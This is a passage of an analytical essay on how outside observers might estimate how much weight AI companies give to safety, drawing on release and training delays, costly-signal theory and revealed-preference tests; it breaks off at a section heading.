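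In the running example, each week of testing costs the company $150 million. Suppose a week of visible caution also earns it $60 million in goodwill, for example because hospitals and banks will pay more for a supplier they trust. The net cost of a week is then $90 million. The sixth week avoided $180 million of expected harm and the seventh would have avoided $100 million, so the estimated range for the company's safety weight, λ, falls from between 0.83 and 1.5 to between 0.5 and 0.9.

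Goodwill lowers the upper limit too, because a company that releases a model gives up the goodwill that another week of testing would have earned. An observer who ignored goodwill might believe that this company counts other people's losses in full, when it counts them at no more than 90 cents on the dollar. If each week of testing earned $150 million or more in goodwill, even a company that gave other people's losses no weight would have tested for the sixth week, and an observer could learn nothing about the company's weight from the delay.

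Customer goodwill can be a reason for a delay only if it depends on the delay. Customers who trust the company because it employs a large safety team will trust it whether it tests for six weeks or seven.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted the weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Amodei added that no incident,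 or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The delay covers only pretraining, not the rest of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. Amodei's essay mentioned two other delays, which Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats as part of this one. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. An observer should record these as three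 separate decisions because their effects differ. The paused releases reduced sales immediately and the internal limits slowed research, while the pretraining delay will reduce sales only from the date when the next model would have reached customers.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them. *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (Europa Press, 2026) adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that Amodei described the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

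Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay slowed the company very little. Another commenter answered that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it. Outside evaluators now working inside the company could settle the matter by checking when Anthropic had originally planned to start the run and how it used the computers reserved for it instead.

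The transfer of staff is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. A lull between two training runs might free people for six weeks, but Anthropic moved them indefinitely. It gave up the work they would otherwise have done on more capable models. That loss may be smaller than it would have been a year earlier, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, largely because of help from AI.

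Anthropic would also gain from both improvements it wanted time to make. Better security helps prevent the theft of a model that was very expensive to build. Better alignment makes a model easier to sell, because customers do not want software that goes beyond its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might have paid for some of this work, so only the rest is evidence of concern for others.

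The company also had reasons to look careful that week. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This could explain why Amodei announced the delay so prominently. It explains the delay itself less well, because an essay calling for regulation would have earned some of the same goodwill without delaying a model.

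Anthropic was under less financial pressure than in September, when The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model before it sold shares, to counter OpenAI's momentum. This was only a week after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had $81 billion from the share sale. As with Rose's smaller airlines, a company might be more careful when it has more money, even if its managers' concern for others hasn't changed.

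### What a rise in the shares can show

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. Anthropic had about 13 billion shares, so the rise at the opening added more than $80 billion to its value. One might therefore think that Anthropic gained financially from the delay.

But the shares were already rising. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that they had gained about 11% on the previous trading day and were up more than 3% before Monday's opening. It appeared 15 minutes before Axios published Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If the essay was not yet widely known at that point, less than four of the seven percentage points could have been a response to it.

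Investors had other reasons to buy. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also lists new "buy" ratings from several banks and bargain hunting after the price had fallen below its $83 starting point. The market was up too, with the Nasdaq Composite gaining 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Economists usually try to isolate the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's movement with its normal pattern, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days and didn't have one yet.

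Even a perfect measurement of the share price's reaction would be too coarse to show what the delay cost. At $150 million a week, a six-week delay costs $900 million, less than a tenth of a percent of a company worth $1.2 trillion. A $10 billion loss would still be a smaller percentage change than the market's rise that day. The share price can only help rule out an enormous loss, since investors would probably have sold if they thought the delay had cost Anthropic a fifth of its value.

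A share price also responds only to what investors did not already expect. A Wedbush analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) thought that investors already expected short delays because of Anthropic's track record, and that revenue would not suffer materially unless the delays grew longer. If investors had priced in a costly delay months before, the announcement would not have moved the shares. Investors may also take a company's decision to wait six weeks in a close race as a sign that it is further ahead than they had thought, and its shares could rise for that reason even if nobody valued the caution.

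If the managers delayed the release expecting the shares to fall, and the shares rose instead, their choice was no less public-spirited. But their next delay will be harder to interpret, because they now have reason to hope that investors will reward it.

### When responsible practice pays

Amodei wants companies to profit from responsible practice. His "race to the top" depends on this, since other companies will copy a practice if it helps Anthropic hire people. In the same essay, he says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

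Both claims can be true if the rewards cover only part of the cost. But the truer the first claim is, the harder it is to find evidence for the second. If the market paid in full for every safety measure, a company that gave safety a weight of zero would adopt the same measures as one that gave it a weight of three. The public would be safer, which is what Amodei wants, but an observer would learn nothing about either company's motives from those measures.

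Responsible practices may help recruiting less than they seem to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise its responsible practices to show that they fit in, which would mislead the companies they turned down about what attracts recruits. An observer could get a better estimate from candidates who had offers from several companies and no longer need to please any of them.

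The order in which companies act also helps to reveal their motives. Suppose Anthropic adopts a practice before anyone knows whether recruits will care about it, and a rival adopts it after losing ten candidates to Anthropic. Anthropic's decision is better evidence of concern for safety than the rival's, because Anthropic risked getting nothing in return. Anthropic's own later decisions are weaker evidence too, once it has learned that the practice attracts recruits.

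Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Similarly, goodwill from a well-publicised delay might reduce scrutiny of a company's next three releases. An observer who credited the delay and ignored those releases would overestimate the weight the company gives safety, which is another reason to choose the cases in advance.

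### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months after it first had models of that class. It said the model was too dangerous to make public, mainly because it could find and exploit security flaws. Only the company's cyber-defence partners had access until June, when Anthropic released Fable, a version with safeguards, to everyone. Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing, but he ends up partly accepting Anthropic's explanation.

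The danger of cyberattacks could have led Anthropic to limit access, but so could a shortage of computing power, a wish for publicity or a fear that the model would be copied. Each reason would imply a different choice of who got the model first and when everyone else got it.

| Reason for limiting access | Who should get the model first | When general release should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | People who fix security flaws | When safeguards are good enough |
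| Scarce computing power | The customers who pay most | When more chips are available |
| Publicity | Well-known customers and reviewers | Once the announcement has had its effect |
| Fear of copying | A few customers under strict contracts | When copying is harder, or a better model is ready |

Anthropic's choice of partners and its addition of safeguards before the general release fit concern about cyber risk better than they fit the other explanations. The claim that the model was unusually capable also has some independent support. Thompson found that Fable made competing models feel "small and dumb", and he could believe both that it was better at finding security flaws and that the cautious release was justified. Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", but as chief executive he has reason to describe his company's product as powerful.

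Computing power was scarce. Thompson describes demand that exceeded supply and prices that had soared, and he suspects that Fable belongs to a new generation of larger models, which usually cost more to run. A shortage reduces what a company gives up by waiting, because it can use the same chips to serve older models. In the running example, if the new model would earn $150 million a week and the chips could earn $110 million a week on older ones, waiting costs only $40 million a week. The sixth week would then imply that λ is at least 0.22, compared with at least 0.83 when the chips have no other use. A jump in Anthropic's capacity in June, or tight limits on how much customers could use Fable at first, would be evidence that the shortage determined the release date.

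Publicity could explain the announcement in April, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic held back the unannounced model for the two months before. Some of that time may have gone to ordinary testing, which a company would need even if it cared about neither publicity nor safety. Anthropic released Fable two months after calling its sister model too dangerous, which looks suspicious only if the new safeguards made little difference.

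AI companies have a sound commercial reason to fear copying. Thompson writes that they have lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models that others, mainly in China, then distil, meaning they train cheaper models on the leading models' outputs. A model that only a few partners can use produces few outputs to train on. By the earlier estimate, a week's delay costs about $150 million, but only about $6 million if rivals need to study the public model before they can catch up. A four-month delay would then cost about $100 million instead of $2.6 billion.

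However, releasing Fable exposed the technology to copying anyway, so waiting for this reason would have helped Anthropic only if it used the four months to make copying harder. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, but does not say when they did so.

The most plausible account is that cyber risk was the main reason for the limited release, and that scarce chips and the fear of copying reduced what Anthropic gave up by limiting it. This suggests that Anthropic probably gives safety some weight. An estimate of how much depends on how many of those four months' sales it could really have made.

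### Orders from governments

A government-ordered delay is not evidence of the company's priorities. GovAI found that regulation explains most late releases in Europe, so most of those delays should not be counted. The same is true of delays caused by the US measures of June 2026, including the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

How a company responds to an order can still be informative. According to the statement that Thompson quotes, the export-control directive of 12 June reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the government's concern. It barred even the company's foreign employees from using the two models. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, which Amazon, one of its investors, had apparently reported. Senior staff went to Washington to resolve what they insisted was a misunderstanding,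 while White House officials suggested that the company was taking a real security concern too lightly.

Thompson asks why a company that warns about dangerous models would fight a government that restricts one. Anthropic answered that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. If so, the suspension prevented almost no harm, and a company that put a very high weight on safety could still oppose it. Outside testers could check this by running the same demonstration on those other models. If the models failed to find the flaws, Anthropic would have been asking to put a more dangerous model back on sale, though perhaps without realising it.

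A government can also cause delays without ordering them. After June 2026, every American developer knew that the authorities could cut off a new model overnight. Suppose a company puts the chance of such a ban at 10% and its cost at $1 billion, and expects another week of work on safeguards to halve that chance. Waiting saves the company an expected $50 million, so the net cost of the week falls from $150 million to $100 million. Delays since then are therefore weaker evidence of concern for others than similar earlier delays. Most of the wait for Mythos came before the order, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

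The six-week delay in November would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post feared the delay was a feint for that reason. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had named AI regulation as a top priority for a new majority. A company that expects new rules may want a recent record of restraint when legislators write them.

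Amodei's proposals would make future delays harder to interpret. He favours rules that would block the training or release of more capable models until their developers had matching safeguards, and suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. If Congress adopted these proposals, only the part of a pause beyond what the law required would be evidence of what a company wanted.

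### The fear of lawsuits

Liability works differently, because it makes the company pay for some of the harm it does to others. Suppose the company in the running example expects courts to make it pay 30% of any damage. Another week of testing then cuts its expected losses by 30 cents for each dollar of harm avoided. The sixth week saves it $54 million, which leaves a net cost of $96 million, and the seventh would have saved it $30 million, leaving a net cost of $120 million. The limits on λ each fall by 0.3, from 0.83 and 1.5 to 0.53 and 1.2, because the company would have given the harm a weight of 0.3 out of self-interest alone.

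The effect can be much larger if the company has to pay only when it has been careless. Amodei supports this principle in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, saying companies should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". After six weeks of testing, the model in the example has a 1.5% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, an expected harm of $300 million. If a court would consider six weeks careless and seven weeks reasonable, a seventh week would cost the company $150 million but remove $300 million in expected liability. Even a company with no concern for anyone else would therefore wait. An observer who left liability out of the calculation would infer from the delay that the company's weight was at least 1.5.

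The fear of lawsuits is probably weaker for the worst harms. A company cannot pay damages greater than it is worth, and victims may be unable to prove which model a criminal used. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but thinks it can't ensure safety on its own because "the incentives do not line up". If a company delays a model over a danger that nobody could successfully sue it for, it is acting on something other than the fear of lawsuits, so the delay is better evidence of concern for safety than a delay over a danger that would worry its lawyers.

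### Costly signals

Economists have studied how an action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell how able an applicant is. A degree can distinguish able applicants from others, even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

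A delay can distinguish AI companies in the same way. The seventh week of testing costs $150 million and avoids $100 million of harm. Suppose that customers reward a company that waits. A careful company with a weight of 1 values the avoided harm at $100 million, while a careless one with a weight of 0.1 values it at $10 million. Each waits if that value plus the reward exceeds $150 million.

| Reward for waiting | Careful company (λ = 1) | Careless company (λ = 0.1) |
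|---|---|---|
| $30m | Releases | Releases |
| $60m | Waits | Releases |
| $150m | Waits | Waits |

If the reward for waiting is between $50 million and $140 million, only the careful company waits, so an observer can tell the two apart. With no reward, both would release, so a moderate reward makes the week's delay more informative. The observer has a problem only when the reward is large enough that the careless company also waits to appear careful.

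*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a Georgetown University study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. It describes four ways a signal can be costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. It can sink costs by spending money or time up front that it can't recover, such as months of work on a safety document. It can take on instalment costs, which it bears over time, such as the sales it loses each week it holds back a model. It can also take on reducible costs, which it bears up front but can later earn back, for example if safety research improves its products.

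The study contrasted OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published at the model's launch in March 2023, with Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude. The card was useful to researchers, but according to the study it failed as a broader signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it and pushed rivals to hurry. Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT was on the market. The study described the lost revenue as an instalment cost, and the delay as a credible sign that Anthropic would not join a rush.

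Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the study. The comparison was also a little unfair to OpenAI. The study compared a document from OpenAI with another company's decision to delay a model, although OpenAI had also held GPT-4 back for months of testing.

People still disagree about what delaying the first Claude cost Anthropic. Its defenders say that by releasing before ChatGPT, it could have won the attention and investment that went to OpenAI. With hindsight, that might have been worth many billions of dollars. But hardly anyone foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a modest research preview. If Anthropic had seen a 5% chance that an early launch would earn it $10 billion, and otherwise expected to gain nothing, its expected loss from waiting would have been $500 million. An observer who used the $10 billion figure instead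 would overestimate the minimum weight Anthropic gave safety by a factor of twenty.

Critics also dispute what the delay achieved. Some argue that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude's abilities, and that this may have encouraged OpenAI to build ChatGPT. If so, keeping Claude off the market might have done little to prevent a race. But what the delay shows about the weight Anthropic gave to safety depends on whether Anthropic expected secrecy to work, and a company that showed its model to outsiders should have expected some talk.

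Anthropic gave up the most business in the last few months of the delay. Once ChatGPT had become a success, Anthropic knew that the market was large and that OpenAI was taking it, yet it waited until March. But holding Claude back prevented less harm in those months, because the public already had a similar chatbot, and Anthropic may also have needed the time to turn a research model into a product. Waiting in the earlier months may have prevented more harm, but Anthropic gave up little business by doing so. We therefore can't confidently infer a high lower limit on the weight Anthropic gave to safety from either period.

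### The most informative delays

A delay is strong evidence of concern for others when the company had enough spare chips and willing customers to sell the model at once, rivals were close behind, no government had asked it to wait, and it had no reason to expect that it would pay for the harm it feared. A delay early in training is weaker evidence than a delay to a finished product, because outsiders find it harder to check that the company was ready to proceed.

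A delay that follows an embarrassing incident is also weaker evidence that a company gives safety much weight, since the company has its reputation to repair. In this respect, Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence than the pauses that it and OpenAI made in the summer. But without an incident, outsiders have less evidence that the extra weeks would prevent any harm. If the company expected them to prevent a great deal, it could have accepted even an expensive delay while giving safety little weight.

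Delays that a company keeps quiet about are especially useful as evidence, because the company can't be seeking publicity. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported the decision, so publicity is an unlikely motive. But most quiet delays never become known, and a company may reveal one years later when doing so benefits it.

The end of a delay can reveal as much about its cause as the beginning. If a company says beforehand what its safeguards must achieve and releases the model when they achieve it, safety probably set the date. If the delay ends when new chips arrive or a rival launches, and the safeguards have barely changed, the date probably had another cause. Anthropic will have to choose in January whether to resume pretraining or extend its delay. It has not published a precise standard for resuming, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether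 it met one. But if it extends the delay, it will do so when investors no longer expect a short wait and when, in Wedbush's view, its revenue could begin to suffer.

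## Testing whether the decisions are close to optimal for any weight

The calculations so far have assumed that a company usually picks the option that best serves its aims. An observer can partly check this by asking whether any single safety weight, λ, fits all of the company's decisions. No single weight fits in the running example. The company accepted a week of testing that cost $150 million and avoided $180 million of expected harm, so λ is at least 0.83. For a later model, it refused a week of testing that would have cost the same and avoided $240 million of expected harm, so λ is at most 0.625.

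Suppose λ is 0.72. The week the company accepted was then worth $130 million to it, 13% less than it paid. The week it refused was worth $173 million and would have cost 13% less than that. The smallest relaxation that reconciles the two choices is therefore about 13% on each inequality.

This is more than the 5% that Varian suggested as the cutoff between small and large departures, but an outsider's estimates are rarely accurate to within 13%. If the refused week would have cost $200 million, both choices fit a weight of 0.83 and the company made no mistake.

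Research on judges suggests that an observer who finds two conflicting release decisions should recheck the dates, costs and test results before blaming the company. For *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers read the hearing records for a sample of judges' decisions that the data seemed unable to explain. In every case in the sample, the explanation was an error in the data, charges from outside the county that the dataset covered, or details that the judge had mentioned but the dataset lacked.

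### Afriat's theorem and his efficiency index

Economists run the same kind of check on shoppers. Afriat's theorem (1967) gives the exact condition under which a list of purchases could have come from someone with stable preferences. Like Samuelson's test, the condition rules out purchases that reveal opposite preferences between two baskets of goods. It also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

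*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example that breaks the condition. In round numbers, a shopper spends $100 on each of two trips. The basket she bought on the second trip would have cost $50 on the first, and the basket she bought on the first would have cost $80 on the second. Each time she passed up the other basket even though it was cheaper, so no stable preference explains both purchases.

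Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of such a conflict. The observer imagines a smaller budget for every shopping trip and shrinks it until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens at 80% of the real budget, so the index is 0.8. Polisson and Quah explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) that an index of 0.95 means some stable preference ranks each basket the shopper bought at least as high as any basket more than 5% cheaper. The index also works for narrower kinds of preference described by a few numbers, such as a single safety weight. On a similar scale, the company in the example scores about 0.87.

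The company's two conflicting choices would be hard to explain even without assuming a fixed weight. Unless its circumstances had changed, a company that prefers less harm would not pay for the less useful week and refuse the more useful one at the same price, however it traded money against harm. Other conflicts are easier to explain. Suppose the company had instead refused to pay $30 million to avoid $40 million of harm. That would put λ at no more than 0.75, which still conflicts with 0.83, but a company that ignores small harms could consistently make both choices. The observer might then replace the single weight with a slightly more complex rule.

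Many studies interpret an index of 0.8 to mean that a shopper wastes 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste implies some aim she could have achieved more cheaply, but no stable aim fits her choices. People who are inconsistent at different rates can also get the same index. In another of his examples, Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of preferences. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates every period, but both score 0.8.

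An observer should therefore also count how many decisions they would have to drop to make the rest consistent. In the running example, dropping one is enough, but the range for λ depends on which one. Without the refusal of the $240 million week, λ is between 0.83 and 1.5, and without the acceptance of the $180 million week, it is between 0.47 and 0.625. Using several measures is safer than relying on one, since *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that every index economists use is either inaccurate or discontinuous (a tiny change in the data can make it jump).

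### Why a short record passes too easily

A company can pass these tests without having a stable weight. If each further week of testing a model avoids less harm than the last and costs the same, every possible release date fits some weight, so a company that chose the date at random would always pass. For such models, an observer can find contradictions only by comparing decisions about different models.

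In the running example, the first model's release after six weeks put λ between 0.83 and 1.5. To be consistent with that range, the company had to accept the $240 million week on one later model and refuse the $60 million week on the other. A company that tossed a coin for each decision would be consistent a quarter of the time. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) make the same point in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, where they compare a shopper whose ten purchases are all consistent to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing.

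Passing a test is weak evidence for a theory if almost any data would have passed. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) accounts for this with a measure by the economist Reinhard Selten, the share of observed behaviour that passes minus the share of all possible behaviour that would. A single model like the one above scores zero, because every release date passes. Five separate yes-or-no choices are a more demanding test, because only six of the 32 possible patterns fit a single weight. A company that passed would score 0.81.

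Coin-tossing is an easy inconsistency to detect. More plausibly, a company might use a weight of 0.8 on some days and 1.2 on others, depending on who is present. Only decisions with break-even weights between the two can reveal this. Suppose one decision in ten falls in that range and the company is equally likely to apply either weight. A record of ten decisions would then contain a contradiction only about 9% of the time, compared with about 96% for a record of a hundred.

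Gauthier and colleagues prove a more general result that gives a number of observations sufficient to detect a departure of a given size with a given confidence. In their simulations, a test of one specific theory of choice under risk needed far fewer observations to detect small departures than a test for any stable preference. The hypothesis that a company uses a single safety weight is also very specific, so a modest number of release decisions has some chance of refuting it.

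### Separating aims from errors

Even a long record of release decisions that fits a weight perfectly would not prove that the company has that weight. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a hidden aim and a hidden decision procedure that turns the aim into action. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any aim, because there is always a procedure that produces that behaviour whatever the aim is.

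Ng and Russell found a milder ambiguity. They assumed that the chooser was competent, and an observer could reduce the ambiguity by watching the same chooser in other circumstances. Here, the observer could know exactly what a company would do in every possible situation and still not know what it was trying to achieve.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, so we can't choose between explanations by simplicity alone. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the aim and the procedure. One absurd explanation is that the company wants nothing and acts as it does regardless. Another is that it wants only to take exactly the actions it takes. A third is that it wants to avoid those actions and always does what it likes least. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

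A sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify the company's biases and how strong they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Preferring the simplest description of a company does not even settle whether its aims are good or bad. A company that wanted to lose money and hurt people, but always picked the worst option by its own standards, would make the same choices as a competent company with a weight of 1. The two descriptions would also be about equally long.

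Nobody would believe this about a real AI company. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, we reject such explanations because of assumptions we bring to the evidence, which they call normative assumptions. People share many of these, which is why they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

For release decisions, two assumptions are enough to restore an answer. The first is that the company wants revenue and does not want to cause harm, which rules out the reversed explanation. The second is a limit on the company's errors, for example that they are small or that they favour waiting as often as releasing. Neither assumption follows from the release record, so the observer should state both and show how the estimate changes without them. If managers might undervalue the benefits of waiting by up to 30%, the range for λ widens from 0.83–1.5 to 0.83–2.14.

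Evidence of how the company reached its decision can replace some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Her call is the same either way, but someone who could see her reasoning would know whether she had considered the cards or Bob's manner.

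Similarly, the minutes of a release meeting might show whether managers compared the remaining risk with the lost sales or discussed only a rival's launch. The observer would still have to check what the terms meant, since "safety risk" might cover only the risk of bad publicity.

### When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

Any model simple enough to use will be wrong in some way about how people decide. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the inferred aim can be almost unrelated to the true one if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes. A wrong noise scale, however, does no harm.

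This last result is compatible with the earlier example, in which the odds between two weights depended heavily on the noise scale, because Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows how often the chooser would take each option. An observer who knew this about an AI company could find the break-even weight at which the company tests half the time, and that weight would be its λ whatever the noise scale. Five choices are far too few to find that weight.

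The alarming results apply to an observer who considers every possible aim. Skalse and Abate note that narrowing the possibilities may help, and estimating only a single weight narrows them severely. For example, if the harm comes after five years and the observer assumes a discount rate of 14% instead of 15%, the estimate of λ changes by only about 4%. But narrowing helps only if the company's true aim is among those the observer considered. If the managers mainly want fame, no value of λ describes their aim, though the calculation will still produce one.

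Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which more accurate models of the decision-maker led to smaller errors in the inferred aims. One way to make a model more accurate is to include specific mistakes the decision-maker tends to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) did this for false beliefs and for temptation, the tendency to overvalue whatever is available immediately.

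In one example, a person goes out to eat three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that treats all mistakes as random noise infers that the person prefers doughnuts. A model that accounts for temptation gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because they took a longer route to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

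Deadlines could tempt a company in the same way. Suppose a company with a weight of 2 plans a seventh week of testing, which costs $150 million in lost sales and avoids harm that it values at $200 million. If the managers count the sales double when the week arrives, because that loss is immediate and the harm is still distant, they will release the model without the extra testing. An observer who has only the release date will conclude that λ is at most 1.5. An observer who also has the original schedules may notice that the company keeps planning a seventh week and dropping it. However, a company might also announce generous schedules that it never meant to keep.

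An observer can also be misled when the chooser is still learning. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a chooser navigating a small grid with one of 25 possible aims, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. When the observer wrongly assumed that the chooser's habits were fixed, it gave the true aim a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Allowing for learning usually helped a great deal, even when the observer had some details of the learning process wrong.

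Giles and Chan also found that a learner can reveal more about what it wants than an experienced chooser, because the way it changes after a good or bad result is evidence too. If an AI company tests one model for four weeks, suffers an incident and tests the next for eight, the two decisions may appear contradictory under a model that assumes the company doesn't learn. But the change may be the best evidence in the record that the company wants to avoid such incidents, although it could be worried mainly about its reputation.

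### Rambachan's test of New York judges

Another test is whether any accurate beliefs would make a set of decisions optimal. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) applies this test to New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, where the main risk is that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, may mind missed court dates less than other judges do, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the file.

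Rambachan first proves that, without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions could reveal a mistake, because a judge's aims might vary with every detail of a case and nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. He adds two assumptions. The first is that some details, such as a history of missing court, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds it. The second is that the courts assign judges to cases almost at random, which lets him put an upper limit on how risky the detained defendants were.

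Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants and detains another group of the same race, and the released group misses court more often than the detained group possibly could have. Then no combination of accurate beliefs, private information and permitted aims would make both decisions optimal. By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

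The 20% is a minimum, because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes that the test cannot detect. A judge who fails the test may still choose well in most cases. Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of risk would do at least as well as the existing system. Letting it decide all the cases of the judges who failed could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detention.

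Nobody learns what harm a shelved model would have done, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. An observer could still check that a company did not release one model while holding back a safer one of similar commercial value. OpenAI passes this check for September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse in two evaluations. But with only one pair of models, a company that chose at random which to release would pass half the time.

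The full test would be much harder to apply to AI companies than to judges, because a judge handles far more cases than a company has models, and nobody assigns models to companies at random. Outside testers could partly make up for this by running the same tests on shelved and released models, which would put bounds on how dangerous the shelved ones could have been.

### Errors by football teams and shops

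Evidence from other industries suggests that competition may not remove large errors from companies, even though those that make them should lose ground. In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), the economist David Romer studied fourth-down decisions in American professional football. On fourth down, a team has one last attempt to gain the yards it needs to keep the ball, and it can make the attempt or kick. Romer estimated which option gave the team better prospects on average. Teams kicked in 959 of the 1,068 cases where the attempt was better, and made the attempt in only nine of the 1,604 cases where kicking was better.

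These teams badly wanted to win, faced the same choice every week and had plenty of data, yet almost all their errors were in the same direction. An observer who assumed that they chose well would have concluded that they valued something besides winning. The coaches could in fact value something else, such as avoiding blame, if people blame them more for a failed gamble than for losing cautiously.

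*Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), by Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, describes a different kind of error. Most of the food, drugstore and general-merchandise chains they studied charged nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers were much more sensitive to price in some stores than in others. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million in profit a year by not setting the most profitable price in each store. However, differences in average prices between chains were broadly what one would expect if the chains chose those averages well.

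An AI company might likewise choose a testing period that suits its typical model and use it for every model. Suppose it always tests for six weeks, at $150 million a week. If the sixth week on a safe model avoids only $40 million of harm, λ is at least 3.75. If a seventh week on a dangerous model would have avoided $500 million, λ is at most 0.3. The company fails the consistency test badly, even though its usual testing period may reflect its priorities quite well. Comparing its average testing time with that of rivals building similar models would be more informative than calculating a weight from either model alone.

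### Random and systematic errors

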